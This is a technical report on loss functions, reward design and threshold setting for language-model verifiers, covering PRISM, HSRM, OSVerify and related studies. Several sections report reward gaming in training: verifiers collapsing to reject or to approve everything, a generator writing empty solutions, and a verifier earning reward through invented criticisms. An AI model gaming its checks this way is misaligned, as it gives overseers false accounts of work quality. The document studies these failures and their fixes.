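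To estimate the partial area on one problem, training sorts the wrong outputs by score, keeps the top fraction β and compares each of them with every correct output. With 100 wrong outputs and β = 5%, only the five highest-scoring wrong outputs are used. *On the Theories Behind Hard Negative Sampling for Recommendation* (2023) uses this estimate to explain why recommendation systems benefit from training on hard negatives: choosing the highest-scoring negatives amounts to optimizing the partial area. The logistic loss used for ordinary pairs also works as a surrogate for these pairs.

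The set of top-scoring wrong outputs changes as the verifier learns, which makes optimisation harder. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) shows that a standard convex loss for the full area under the curve becomes non-convex when it covers only part of the curve, so training may settle on a poor solution. *Towards a Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Critical Applications through Approximated Partial AUC* (2025) reselects the hard subset at every step. *When AUC meets DRO* (2022) develops methods with convergence guarantees for deep networks and tests them on images and graphs.

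No published experiment appears to have trained a language-model verifier with a partial-area loss and measured which outputs it selects. In theory, such a loss should help when a system draws many samples, but there are at least two obstacles.

The first is the number of samples. With the base rate and TPR of the running example, 95% precision requires an FPR of at most 1.18%. Measuring an FPR that low on a single problem takes at least 85 wrong outputs, because with fewer, a single false positive would put the measured rate above the limit. Li and Zhu drew only 64 solutions per training problem, correct and wrong combined. Pooling problems would supply more wrong outputs, but the loss would then partly reward the verifier for recognising easy problems.

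Mislabelled outputs are the other obstacle. Li and Zhu labelled about 255,000 solutions with a rule-based checker, then used a language model to review those not marked correct. The review changed 7,650 labels from wrong to correct and only 138 the other way. A good verifier gives correct solutions high scores even when they are mislabelled as wrong, so they would be common among the top-scoring "wrong" solutions. A partial-area loss would then train the verifier to reject them.

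*Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) offers a possible remedy, which its experiments tested on ten other datasets. It uses only examples known to be positive and a mixed set with no labels. An answer checker provides something similar, because its acceptances are reliable and its rejections are not. The method relies on the fact that the overall acceptance rate combines the TPR and the FPR, so

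FPR = (acceptance rate − p × TPR) / (1 − p).

In the running example, the FPR is (0.26 − 0.2 × 0.9) / 0.8, or 10%. This calculation doesn't require labeling any output as wrong, but it does require the base rate, and an error in the base rate carries over to the FPR.

### Hard negatives

Training on hard negatives is a simpler way to focus on plausible mistakes. In an example from *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025), a customer buys four $3 notebooks at a 10% discount and pays with $20. The solution correctly calculates the discounted total of $10.80 but then subtracts the original $12 from $20, giving $8.00 in change instead of $9.20. A verifier that judges by style or by most of the steps would accept this solution.

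Developers can collect incorrect examples from the generator's own mistakes or make them by editing correct solutions. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) samples four wrong answers per problem from the model. If a problem is so easy that the model keeps answering correctly, the paper's method creates wrong answers by changing an operator or reversing a sign. Edited examples are easy to produce, but a verifier may learn to recognise traces of the editing instead of the error.

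*RelPRM* (2026) trains a step verifier for questions about images, using edits whose effects a program can check. Its ranking loss applies to edits that change whether a step is true, and another loss term keeps the score stable when an edit changes only irrelevant details. The verifier also trains on individual labels with cross-entropy, because a ranking loss alone does not give scores a fixed meaning.

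Training a verifier with a pairwise loss does not ensure that it penalises small errors. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) trained code verifiers with the Bradley–Terry loss, using up to six randomly sampled pairs of programs per problem. In Python, "/" divides exactly and "//" rounds down, so confusing them can break a program. On programming-contest problems, programs with "/" in place of "//" made up 2.9% of all candidates and 3.4% of those the verifier ranked in its top 16, so it was evidently not penalising the mistake.

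Running a few tests before ranking greatly improved selection. With 64 programs per problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier chose a correct one 6.3% of the time alone and 18.1% of the time after ten tests had removed the programs that failed. The full test suite achieved 20.7%. Choosing the most common program among those that passed the ten tests, instead of using the verifier, achieved 17.1%, so most of the improvement came from the tests.

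Orlanski and colleagues also report that the programs removed by tests had been ranked about 31 places too high out of 128, measured against the average rank of programs containing syntax errors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten tests removed at least 90% of the contest programs, and the average rank of such a large group has to be near the middle.

### How PRISM trains a step verifier

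PRISM combines a pairwise loss with hard negatives introduced on a schedule. Agrawal and colleagues began with an imbalance in PRM800K, a widely used dataset for training step verifiers. Only 14.2% of its solutions are fully correct, but 73.1% of its steps are correct, because a wrong solution usually contains many good steps. They argue that cross-entropy training on such data teaches verifiers to approve plausible steps too readily.

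The table shows how five existing verifiers performed on PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgments.

| Verifier | FPR | TPR | TPR/FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 78.8% | 95.5% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69.3% | 95.4% | 1.4 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 49.1% | 83.3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 82.9% | 2.0 |
| GenPRM-7B | 26.1% | 52.3% | 2.0 |

ReasonEval and the Qwen verifier caught fewer than a third of the wrong steps. GenPRM caught about three quarters of them, but it also rejected nearly half of the correct ones.

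Imbalanced labels may not be the main cause of the high FPR. By the argument about weights, a surplus of correct steps should mostly make the threshold too lenient, which developers can fix without retraining. Agrawal and colleagues also fine-tuned the Qwen verifier on their pairwise training data with a pointwise loss, which judges each step separately. That data has one wrong step for every correct one, yet the FPR fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%, compared with 61.8% after pairwise training.

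PRISM's loss is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to two candidate next steps that follow the same partial solution. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the difference from cross-entropy with a correct step that scores 0.85 and a subtly wrong one that scores 0.80. Cross-entropy pushes the wrong step's score hard towards zero, which may also lower the correct step's score because the two share most of their reasoning. The pairwise loss only widens the gap between the two scores. That is enough to choose between the steps, but a verifier that accepts any step scoring above 0.5 would still accept the wrong one.

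The hard negatives come from temporal lookahead, which takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a wrong next step. For example, the final root of a quadratic equation is a wrong next step if the simplifications leading to it are still missing. This method requires no new human labels and increased the number of pairs from about 26,000 to about 220,000.

The verifier learns to reject steps that come too early, even when they are mathematically true, as well as steps that are false. This could create false negatives for a generator that safely skips routine algebra.

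The curriculum sorts the pairs by the gap between the verifier's scores for the correct and the wrong step. Training starts with gaps of 0.5 or more and moves on to smaller ones in four rounds. The curriculum discards pairs in which the wrong step scores higher, because Agrawal and colleagues consider them too hard to learn from reliably. Those pairs are the verifier's worst ranking errors, and because they are left out of training, PRISM can correct them only indirectly. The filtering left 132,000 pairs.

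Agrawal and colleagues applied PRISM to the Qwen verifier and tested it with parts of the method left out.

| Training | FPR | TPR | TPR/FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifier | 69.3% | 95.4% | 1.38 |
| Pointwise loss, with lookahead pairs | 67.0% | 94.0% | 1.40 |
| Pairwise loss, without lookahead pairs | 61.1% | 92.4% | 1.51 |
| The same, with curriculum | 60.6% | 92.8% | 1.53 |
| Full PRISM | 47.1% | 87.3% | 1.85 |

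The pairwise loss and the lookahead pairs worked much better together than either did alone. The curriculum made little difference on the smaller dataset, and the table does not isolate its effect on the larger one. Different boundaries for the rounds gave final FPRs of 45.7% and 49.0%, so the result does not depend on one particular set of boundaries. The method also lowered ReasonEval's FPR from 78.8% to 61.7%, but its FNR rose to 13.6%.

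PRISM's lower FPR came with a lower TPR, so a stricter threshold could explain part of the change. If the original verifier's ROC curve is concave, its measured point implies that its TPR would have been between 65% and 92% at a threshold with an FPR of 47.1%. PRISM's TPR of 87.3% is inside that range, so the table alone cannot show that the ranking improved. Better evidence comes from a plot of both error rates at many thresholds, where PRISM had a better tradeoff than the original verifier.

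Agrawal and colleagues also give a proof that pairwise training lowers the FPR at any given TPR. The proof assumes that, compared with cross-entropy, pairwise training raises the scores of all correct steps and lowers those of all wrong steps by the same amount. This assumption directly implies a better ROC curve, so the support for the claim comes from the measurements.

The rise in false negatives may matter more than the paper suggests. Suppose a system accepts a solution only if the verifier accepts all ten of its steps, and errors are independent across steps. The original verifier would accept 62% of fully correct solutions, while PRISM would accept only 26%. Adding or averaging step scores keeps these errors from compounding, but a system that requires every step to pass would have to sample many more solutions to find a correct one it accepts.

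Results were mixed on ProcessBench, which tests whether verifiers can find the first error in a solution. Its F1 score combines how often a verifier catches flawed solutions with how often it passes correct ones. By the final round, F1 had risen from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K, slipped from 77.2 to 77.0 on MATH and fallen by one to two points on two sets of olympiad problems. On MATH, the share of flawed solutions the verifier caught rose from 67.0% to 72.6%, but the share of correct solutions it passed fell from 91.1% to 82.0%.

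Selection improved more clearly: Agrawal and colleagues report gains of up to 33% with best-of-N and up to 22% with guided beam search, in which the verifier chooses partial solutions to continue. The best-of-N tests used mathematics and programming problems, and the gains were largest for Llama, a generator from a different model family than the verifier. Both figures are maximums across several settings, and the MATH-500 results come from only 100 problems, so chance can easily shift an accuracy by several points.

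The theorem that motivates PRISM does not fully explain these gains. It concerns a verifier with only two possible scores, while PRISM trains verifiers that give continuous scores. With continuous scores, selection among many samples depends on the highest scores, and an FPR of 47.1% is far from the high-score end of the ROC curve. The experiments also chose answers by a vote weighted by verifier scores instead of returning the highest-scoring solution.

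Training a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with rewards from PRISM instead of the original verifier raised the generator's accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500. Accuracy on two harder benchmarks, Minerva and Olympiad, fell by up to one percentage point.

### Comparing losses on the same verifier

HSRM is a cleaner test of the loss function because Li and Zhu changed nothing else. Their verifier has only about 2 million parameters and reads the generator's hidden states (its internal activations as it writes) at the end of each reasoning step. They trained it with each of three losses on solutions by Qwen3-1.7B and used it to choose the best of eight solutions.

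| Loss | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K AUC | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise (Bradley–Terry) | 85.9% | 0.718 | 66.9% | 0.620 |
| Listwise (ListMLE) | 84.6% | 0.694 | 66.7% | 0.614 |
| Cross-entropy | 83.9% | 0.687 | 66.6% | 0.587 |

On GSM8K, the pairwise loss gave accuracy two percentage points higher than cross-entropy, or about 17 more of the 819 test questions correct. This gap was several times the variation between training runs. On MATH-500, the differences in accuracy were smaller than the variation between runs, but the pairwise loss still had a clearly higher AUC (calculated for each problem and then averaged) than cross-entropy.

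The result does not rule out listwise losses in general. ListMLE needs a complete ordering of the candidates, so it has to rank equally correct solutions arbitrarily. The listwise loss described earlier can avoid this problem by giving all correct solutions the same target.

A broader comparison found that no type of loss was best overall. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) trained the same small ranking model with six losses on nine datasets of personalised writing. Pairwise losses were best on four datasets, listwise losses on four and squared error on one, but the differences were small. The task was to find the text most similar to a reference, so the targets were degrees of similarity. Pairwise losses may have a larger advantage when outputs are simply right or wrong.

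Giving the verifier better information can matter more than changing the loss. In Li and Zhu's experiments on GSM8K, a verifier of similar size that read only the text of the solutions reached an accuracy of 82.2% and an AUC of 0.519, barely better than chance. Reading the hidden states raised these to 86.3% and 0.714. The gain in accuracy was about twice that from replacing cross-entropy with the pairwise loss. The Neyman–Pearson lemma helps explain this result, because a verifier's inputs determine the best ROC curve it can reach under any loss, and new information can raise that curve.

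Kim and colleagues kept the ordinary cross-entropy loss and improved selection by having the verifier examine all the candidate answers to a problem together, so it can use agreement between them as evidence. With 64 candidates per problem on AMC12, a set of competition problems, it chose a correct answer 58.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the best verifier that scored each candidate separately. The advantage was consistent only with 16 or more candidates. A version of the verifier that scored one candidate at a time did about as well as a much simpler model, so the gain came from comparing candidates.

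## Reward design for verifiers that reason in text

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a language-model judge that critiques a solution and then gives a verdict. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes the basic setup. Each training example contains a question, a candidate solution and a label for whether the solution is correct. The model writes its judgment, and a program compares the verdict with the label and returns a reward. Under GRPO, each group contains several judgments of the same solution.

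This setup does not reward the critique itself, so the critique improves only where better reasoning leads to better verdicts. It can also disappear during training. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) switched off a small model's extended reasoning, and within 100 training steps its judgments shrank from over 500 tokens to little more than "The answer is correct". They were also less accurate than those of the same model with reasoning switched on.

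Some models need fine-tuning before they can learn from a reward. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that their base models almost never wrote a usable critique and sometimes just repeated the instructions. They therefore had another small model write critiques using the reference solution, kept those that ended in the right verdict, and fine-tuned the verifier on them. With 16 solutions per problem, the fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter verifier selected a correct answer 55.5% of the time, about the same as a majority vote (55.7%). Reinforcement learning raised the verifier's rate to 58.2%. For a 7-billion-parameter verifier, the gain was smaller, from 62.2% to 63.0%.

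### How the reward table sets the verifier's leaning

A verdict has four possible outcomes, and the developer chooses a reward for each.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | R_TP | R_FN |
| Wrong solution | R_FP | R_TN |

Suppose that, on the evidence available to the verifier, a solution has a probability q of being correct. Accepting it earns more on average than rejecting it when

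q > (R_TN − R_FP) / ((R_TN − R_FP) + (R_TP − R_FN)).

Elkan's cost rule, with lost rewards as the costs, gives the probability of correctness above which accepting an output has a higher expected reward than rejecting it. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, this cutoff is 50%. Changing the reward for a false acceptance from 0 to −8 raises the cutoff to 90%.

GRPO can cancel this adjustment because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If all the verdicts in a group are on the same solution, they can receive only two different rewards, one for right verdicts and one for wrong ones. Suppose six of eight verdicts reject a wrong solution and two accept it. After the subtraction and division, each rejection counts as +0.58 and each acceptance as −1.73, whether the reward for a false acceptance was 0 or −8. The size of the penalty matters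 if the group mixes verdicts on correct and wrong solutions, or if developers leave out the division, as Yang and colleagues did.

### Why a verifier may learn to reject everything

Hard problems produce many more wrong solutions than correct ones, and a verifier trained on them can score well without reading the solutions. Suppose 750 of 1,000 training solutions are wrong and each correct verdict earns a reward of 1. The table compares a verifier that rejects everything with one that has a TPR and a TNR of 70%.

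| Training solutions | Average reward for rejecting everything | Average reward with TPR and TNR of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 750 wrong, 250 correct | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 500 wrong, 500 correct | 0.50 | 0.70 |

On the unbalanced data, learning to tell correct solutions from wrong ones would lower the reward. A verifier earns more than one that rejects everything only if its ratio of TPR to FPR exceeds the ratio of wrong to correct solutions, which is 3 in the first row. The language-model judges measured earlier on MATH-500 had ratios of 2.5 and 1.8, so they would have earned more by rejecting everything.

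When Yang and colleagues trained a verifier on solutions of which about 75% were wrong, it quickly drifted towards rejecting every solution. Sampling equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions fixed this. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), a verifier for scientific answers, uses the same balance so that the model cannot rely on how common each label is.

Pan and colleagues report a more severe collapse in a system with no labelled answers, which treated the majority answer to each question as correct. One version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated solutions, verified them and revised the ones it rejected. Its TPR fell almost to zero while its TNR rose to nearly 100%, and final accuracy dropped from about 45% to nearly zero because the model kept revising correct solutions. Their own method, which balanced the numbers of majority and minority answers, avoided the collapse. It also used GRPO instead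 of PPO as the training algorithm, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from balancing. With another small model, the method raised the TNR from about 22% to nearly 50% while the FNR stayed at around 5%.

Per-class rewards are an alternative to balanced sampling. In the example, tripling the reward for a right verdict on a correct solution gives both verifiers the same relative rewards as balanced data. But if GRPO compares only verdicts on the same solution, it cancels this weighting too. Balanced sampling still works, because it changes how many solutions of each kind the verifier trains on.

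Training a verifier on balanced data may make it accept too many wrong solutions when correct ones are rare. A solution that looks equally typical of correct and wrong ones has a 50% chance of being correct in balanced data, but only a 20% chance if 20% of the generator's solutions are correct. Developers therefore still have to adjust the verifier's threshold.

Equal numbers are also not enough if one verdict offers more ways to earn rewards. *SEVA* (2026) trained a verifier to decide whether a source supports a claim. The verifier could earn separate rewards for naming the type of error in an unsupported claim and for suggesting a fix, but only one reward for a supported claim. It called too many claims unsupported, which the paper attributes to this difference. The paper proposes normalising rewards separately for each label but does not test this.

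### Why a verifier may learn to accept everything

The opposite collapse can occur when a model is rewarded for its responses according to its own verdicts. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained one model to write responses and check them against a list of requirements. Either better responses or more lenient checks could raise the reward, and nothing in the training favored better responses. The model began to approve almost everything, and its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell by roughly 19 points over 400 steps.

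Even with accurate labels, training the generator and verifier together can fail. *V1* (2026) describes a loop in which the generator writes empty solutions because the verifier can easily recognise them as wrong and earn a high reward. To prevent this, the method trains the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct solution. The verifier scores both solutions, and a score earns a reward only if it is within 0.2 of the true label, so scores near the middle of the range earn nothing.

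*ProofVerifier* (2026) found that the way training weights long and short judgments can bias a verifier towards acceptance. Verifiers of written proofs often start out permissive, and a brief approval of a correct proof earns the same reward as a careful check. If each judgment has equal total weight, training reinforces each token of a short approval more strongly than each token of a long analysis. Giving all tokens equal weight instead favours long, repetitive analyses. The paper combines the two weightings.

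### A heavier penalty for false acceptance

As the earlier self-checking results showed, language models tend to approve their own wrong answers. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, tried to correct this leaning with unequal rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right verdict, either way | +1.0 |
| False negative | −0.3 |
| False positive | −0.8 |
| Badly formatted response | −1.0 |

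The system has no labelled answers. One model writes 64 answers to each question, and when at least 60% of them agree, the system treats the majority answer as correct when training the verifier. When agreement is below 40%, the verifier checks each of the five most common answers eight times. The most common answer that passes more than half of its checks becomes the training label. If no answer does, the system skips the question.

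The false-positive ratio stayed high throughout training with a symmetric reward but fell to about 0.6 with the unequal rewards. The paper does not define this ratio. It could be the false-positive rate, in which case the verifier still accepted about 60% of wrong answers, or the share of mistakes that were false positives, in which case false positives still outnumbered false negatives by about three to two.

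The modest effect is unsurprising, because the rewards move the cutoff only from 50% to 1.8/3.1, or 58%. Li and colleagues also normalise the rewards for each prompt. If a prompt contains a single candidate answer, this cancels the difference between −0.3 and −0.8 except in groups with badly formatted responses. If the normalisation pools all the candidates for a question, the difference remains.

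The experiment compared the two reward tables only on the false-positive ratio, so it does not show whether the stricter table made the generator more accurate. Training on majority answers alone gave Qwen3-4B an average accuracy of 32.7% on six benchmarks, and the full system raised this to 42.5%, but the full system also changed the generator's reward to encourage varied solutions. Without that change, adding the verifier improved single-attempt accuracy on three of five benchmarks and lowered it on the other two.

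### Rewarding the choice of the best candidate

A verifier that must pick the best of several candidates cannot reject them all. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained code verifiers this way. Each example contained two to five programs for the same problem, exactly one of which passed every test. The verifier reasoned about the programs without running them and named the best. It received a reward of 1 for the right choice, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for breaking the required format.

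They compared this reward with three alternatives on a 7-billion-parameter verifier. The table gives accuracy at choosing between two programs.

| Training format | Accuracy, one judgment | Accuracy, eight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from a pair | 77.2% | 80.1% |
| Score both programs in a pair | 78.2% | 82.2% |
| Choose from a list of two to five | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Score every program in a list | 77.4% | 80.8% |

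Choosing from a list worked best, even though the test used pairs. One likely reason is that random guesses are rewarded less often. They are right half the time with pairs but only 32% of the time with the study's test lists, so a correct choice from a list is better evidence of sound reasoning. However, the advantage over scoring pairs was small, and was within the margin of error with eight judgments.

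Reasoning before the verdict helped the smallest verifiers little but was essential at 14 billion parameters. Learning from wrong verdicts as well as right ones also stabilised training for the larger verifiers. When the 14-billion-parameter verifier learned only from its correct verdicts, using all of them, its accuracy averaged 51.2%. Limiting it to five correct verdicts per example raised the average to 67.2%, because easy examples, which produce many correct verdicts, no longer dominated training.

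This reward suits a verifier that chooses among outputs when at least one is likely to be correct. It does not train the verifier to recognise when every candidate is wrong, a case that best-of-N without a threshold also fails to handle.

### Checking whether the criticisms are real

A verifier can reach the right verdict through a false criticism. Yang and colleagues kept only critiques with the right verdict, but human readers who checked samples of 30 judged 77% to 80% of the critiques accurate. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in the reward for a verifier of mathematical proofs.

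The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs on the same scale. The initial reward was 1 minus the gap between the two scores, provided the response had the right format. A verifier could therefore earn the full reward for giving a fatally flawed proof a score of 0, even if the flaw it reported didn't exist.

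To close this loophole, experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The new reward is a product:

reward = format × score accuracy × quality of the analysis.

Because the terms multiply, a correct score supported only by invented problems now receives no reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier also supplied the quality ratings, so part of the rise could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that model rates highly.

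Accurate criticisms are useful even when the verdicts do not improve, because a generator can use them to revise a proof. Shao and colleagues also trained their generator to criticise its own work, since it tended to call its proofs correct when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. The proof determines 76% of the reward and the self-assessment 24%. A generator that writes a worthless proof receives 0.24 if it accurately explains why the proof fails, and nothing if it calls the proof correct.

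The meta-verifier eventually replaced human labelling as well. The system analyses each new proof many times and has the meta-verifier check every reported problem. The proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave it if enough of the analyses with that score hold up, and a 1 if no reported problem holds up. Shao and colleagues used only these labels in their last two rounds of training and report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment.

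### OSVerify

The meta-verifier improves the criticisms during training. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) introduced OSVerify, which also uses a check of each criticism to decide whether to reject a solution. OSVerify is meant for research problems where AI systems produce more candidate solutions than experts can read. It aims to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting at most a set share of valid ones. In this report's terms, it minimises the FPR under a cap on the FNR, which reverses the roles the two errors had in the earlier Neyman–Pearson example.

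Ordinary accuracy would be a poor goal, because rejecting everything is highly accurate when valid solutions are rare. Nie and colleagues instead count how many solutions experts must read for each valid one that passes:

reviews per valid solution = 1 + ((1 − p) × FPR) / (p × (1 − FNR)).

The average number of accepted solutions that experts read for each valid one is 1 divided by the verifier's precision. If 2% of solutions are valid and the FNR is 5%, a verifier that rejects 38% of invalid solutions leaves experts about 33 solutions to read for each valid one. Rejecting 90% of invalid solutions at the same FNR reduces this to about six.

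#### Proposing and validating errors

OSVerify separates the search for errors from the decision about whether they matter. The error proposer examines the whole solution, then splits it in two and may split each part again. For each piece, it lists anything that might invalidate the solution, with the full problem and solution still in view. It is meant to miss as little as possible, so it also raises many false alarms.

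The error validator classifies one proposed error at a time as not real, real but minor, or substantial enough to invalidate the solution. It usually repeats this 16 times for each error, and the error's score is the share of "substantial" verdicts. The solution's score is the highest score among its proposed errors, and OSVerify rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold.

Judging a specific proposed error seems easier than judging a whole solution. On research-level problems, gpt-oss-120b had an AUC of 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for individual proposed errors. These figures are not directly comparable, because people labelled the whole solutions, whereas a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were substantial.

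The validator needs a very low false-alarm rate because one confirmed error is enough to reject a solution. If the proposer flags ten nonexistent errors in a valid solution and the validator independently confirms each with 1% probability, the solution has about a 10% chance of being rejected.

#### Labels and training

Nie and colleagues trained only the validator. Every error proposed in a valid solution is a false alarm or a minor issue, so they labeled all of these negative. Errors proposed in an invalid solution are harder to label because some may not be fatal. For these solutions, the proposer and the untrained validator could see the reference answer and any grading guidelines. The validator judged each proposed error five times, and the researchers labeled the error positive if at least three verdicts called it substantial and discarded it otherwise.

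They also dropped examples that the untrained validator always judged correctly without the reference answer, which left 784 positive and 903 negative examples. When they skipped the check on errors from invalid solutions, the share of invalid solutions that the trained validator rejected at an FNR of 5% fell by 4.8, 0.6 and 2.3 percentage points on the three benchmarks.

During training, a verdict earns the usual reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. For a negative example, both "unreal" and "minor" count as correct. GRPO compares eight judgments of the same proposed error, and the sampling balances errors from valid and invalid solutions. The reward does not include the cap on the FNR, which Nie and colleagues enforce after training by choosing a threshold on measured data.

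#### Results

OSVerify was tested on three sets of mathematical solutions: Putnam100 (from an undergraduate competition), Hard2Verify (also competition level) and FirstProof-Eval (from research problems). The tests deliberately used relatively weak models to imitate problems beyond a verifier's own ability. The voting baseline judges the whole solution 16 times and sets a threshold on the share of rejections. The table gives the percentage of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected at each cap on the false-negative rate.

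| Benchmark | FNR cap | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.8% |
| Putnam100 | 5% | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Putnam100 | 10% | 45.5% | 77.9% | 92.3% |
| Hard2Verify | 0% | 60.9% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Hard2Verify | 5% | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Hard2Verify | 10% | 75.6% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 0% | 29.5% | 50.4% | 57.8% |
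| FirstProof-Eval | 5% | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 10% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 62.7% |

At the 5% cap, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid solutions that experts would have to read, compared with voting, by 52%, 50% and 34% on the three benchmarks, an average of 46%. With the trained validator, the average reduction was 57%, but 38% of the invalid research-level solutions still passed.

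More computation alone does not explain the gain, since increasing the number of whole-solution votes from 16 to 64 did not help on Putnam100 or FirstProof-Eval. With about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100 and the 5% cap, voting rejected 41.4% of invalid solutions, OSVerify rejected 86.2%, and the trained version rejected 94.8%. But the advantage depends on the model. With GPT-5 mini on Hard2Verify, voting rejected 82.9% and OSVerify rejected 85.7%.

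The large effect of training on Putnam100 may partly reflect how Nie and colleagues built the benchmark. Its valid solutions are official ones, while language models wrote the invalid ones, so a validator could benefit from recognising the difference in style. More than 60% of the training examples also came from Putnam problems. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote both kinds of solution, training did not help. Nie and colleagues explain the Hard2Verify result differently, saying that the untrained validator was already confirming nearly all the fatal errors the proposer could find.

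The caps in the table are also less certain than they look, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to measure performance, and the benchmarks contain only 50, 37 and 35 valid solutions. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, a verifier that rejected none of 35 valid solutions could still have a true FNR of up to about 8%, at 95% confidence.

In a separate test, a calibration rule set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. With a target FNR of 5%, OSVerify without the trained validator rejected two of the 50 valid solutions in Putnam100 and 45 of the 58 invalid ones. Voting could meet the target only by accepting every solution. This test is better evidence of how the method would work in practice, though the new problems came from the same competition.

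Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify with stronger models on current research. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints they examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after corrections. OSVerify was also the verifier in a system that proved three open statements in the Langlands program. These cases show that OSVerify can find errors other reviewers missed, but they do not measure its FPR or FNR.

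### Discovery and automatic deployment

Nie and colleagues cap the FNR because they consider missing a valid solution the worse error in scientific discovery. Valid solutions to hard problems are rare, and the generator may not produce another. An invalid solution that passes takes an expert some time to check, but the expert can still reject it.

This argument assumes that experts eventually read everything that passes. Suppose a system produces 10,000 solutions, 20 of them valid, and experts can read 100. A verifier with an FNR of zero and an FPR of 10% passes 1,018 solutions, so experts who read 100 at random find about two valid ones. A verifier with an FNR of 50% and an FPR of 0.5% passes about 60, so experts can read them all and find the ten valid ones. When review time is this scarce, false positives also cause missed discoveries, and a strict cap on the FNR can be the wrong goal.

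In automatic deployment, nobody checks the output after the verifier, so a false positive goes straight into use. A false negative often leads only to another attempt or an unanswered question. Li and colleagues similarly penalise false positives more heavily because their system trains the generator on accepted answers without human review.

Yang and colleagues measure this tradeoff with a score that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Their system withholds an answer when too few critiques support it. On a scale where 100 is perfect, their 1.5-billion-parameter verifier scored 32.7, compared with 11.4 for a majority vote. The majority vote had to answer every question, so the fairer comparison is with an existing reward model that could also withhold answers, which scored 17.6.

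The intended use also affects which solutions should count as correct. Nie and colleagues note that a minor error may be acceptable in a proof sketch but cause a serious accident in production. A validator trained to accept solutions with minor errors would need training on new labels before it could approve software for release. Even with a stricter threshold, its score would still estimate only how likely a solution is to contain an error that is substantial by the old standard.

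## Setting thresholds that keep error rates below a target

A good loss function or reward can make a verifier's errors rarer, but it doesn't guarantee a particular error rate on new outputs, because a flexible model can fit its training examples much better than new ones. To support a claim such as "the false-negative rate is below 5%", a developer needs labelled outputs that weren't used to train the verifier or choose its threshold.

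### How many labelled outputs a claim needs

Suppose a verifier with a fixed threshold accepts all n of a set of new correct outputs. If its true FNR were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 4.8% when n is 59. A higher FNR would make it even less likely. A developer who sees no rejections among 59 new correct outputs can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the FNR is below 5%.

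In general, to show that an error rate is below a cap r, the number of error-free outputs must be at least

n = log δ / log(1 − r),

where δ is the acceptable risk of a false claim, here 5%. For small caps this is about 3/r. If the verifier makes one error in the sample, the claim needs roughly 60% more outputs.

| Cap on the error rate | Outputs needed with no errors | Outputs needed with one error |
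|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Developers measure the FNR on correct outputs and the FPR on wrong ones. If 2% of a generator's outputs are correct, a developer has to label about 2,950 outputs to find 59 correct ones. At that base rate, 95% precision requires an FPR of about 0.1%, as calculated earlier. To support a claim that the verifier meets this rate, the developer also needs about 3,000 wrong outputs, all of which the verifier rejects.

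### Choosing a threshold from ordered scores

These numbers no longer apply if the developer uses the same outputs to choose the threshold. Developers commonly pick the most lenient threshold that lets through at most 5% of the wrong outputs in the sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this approach on 1,000 simulated datasets. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true error rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

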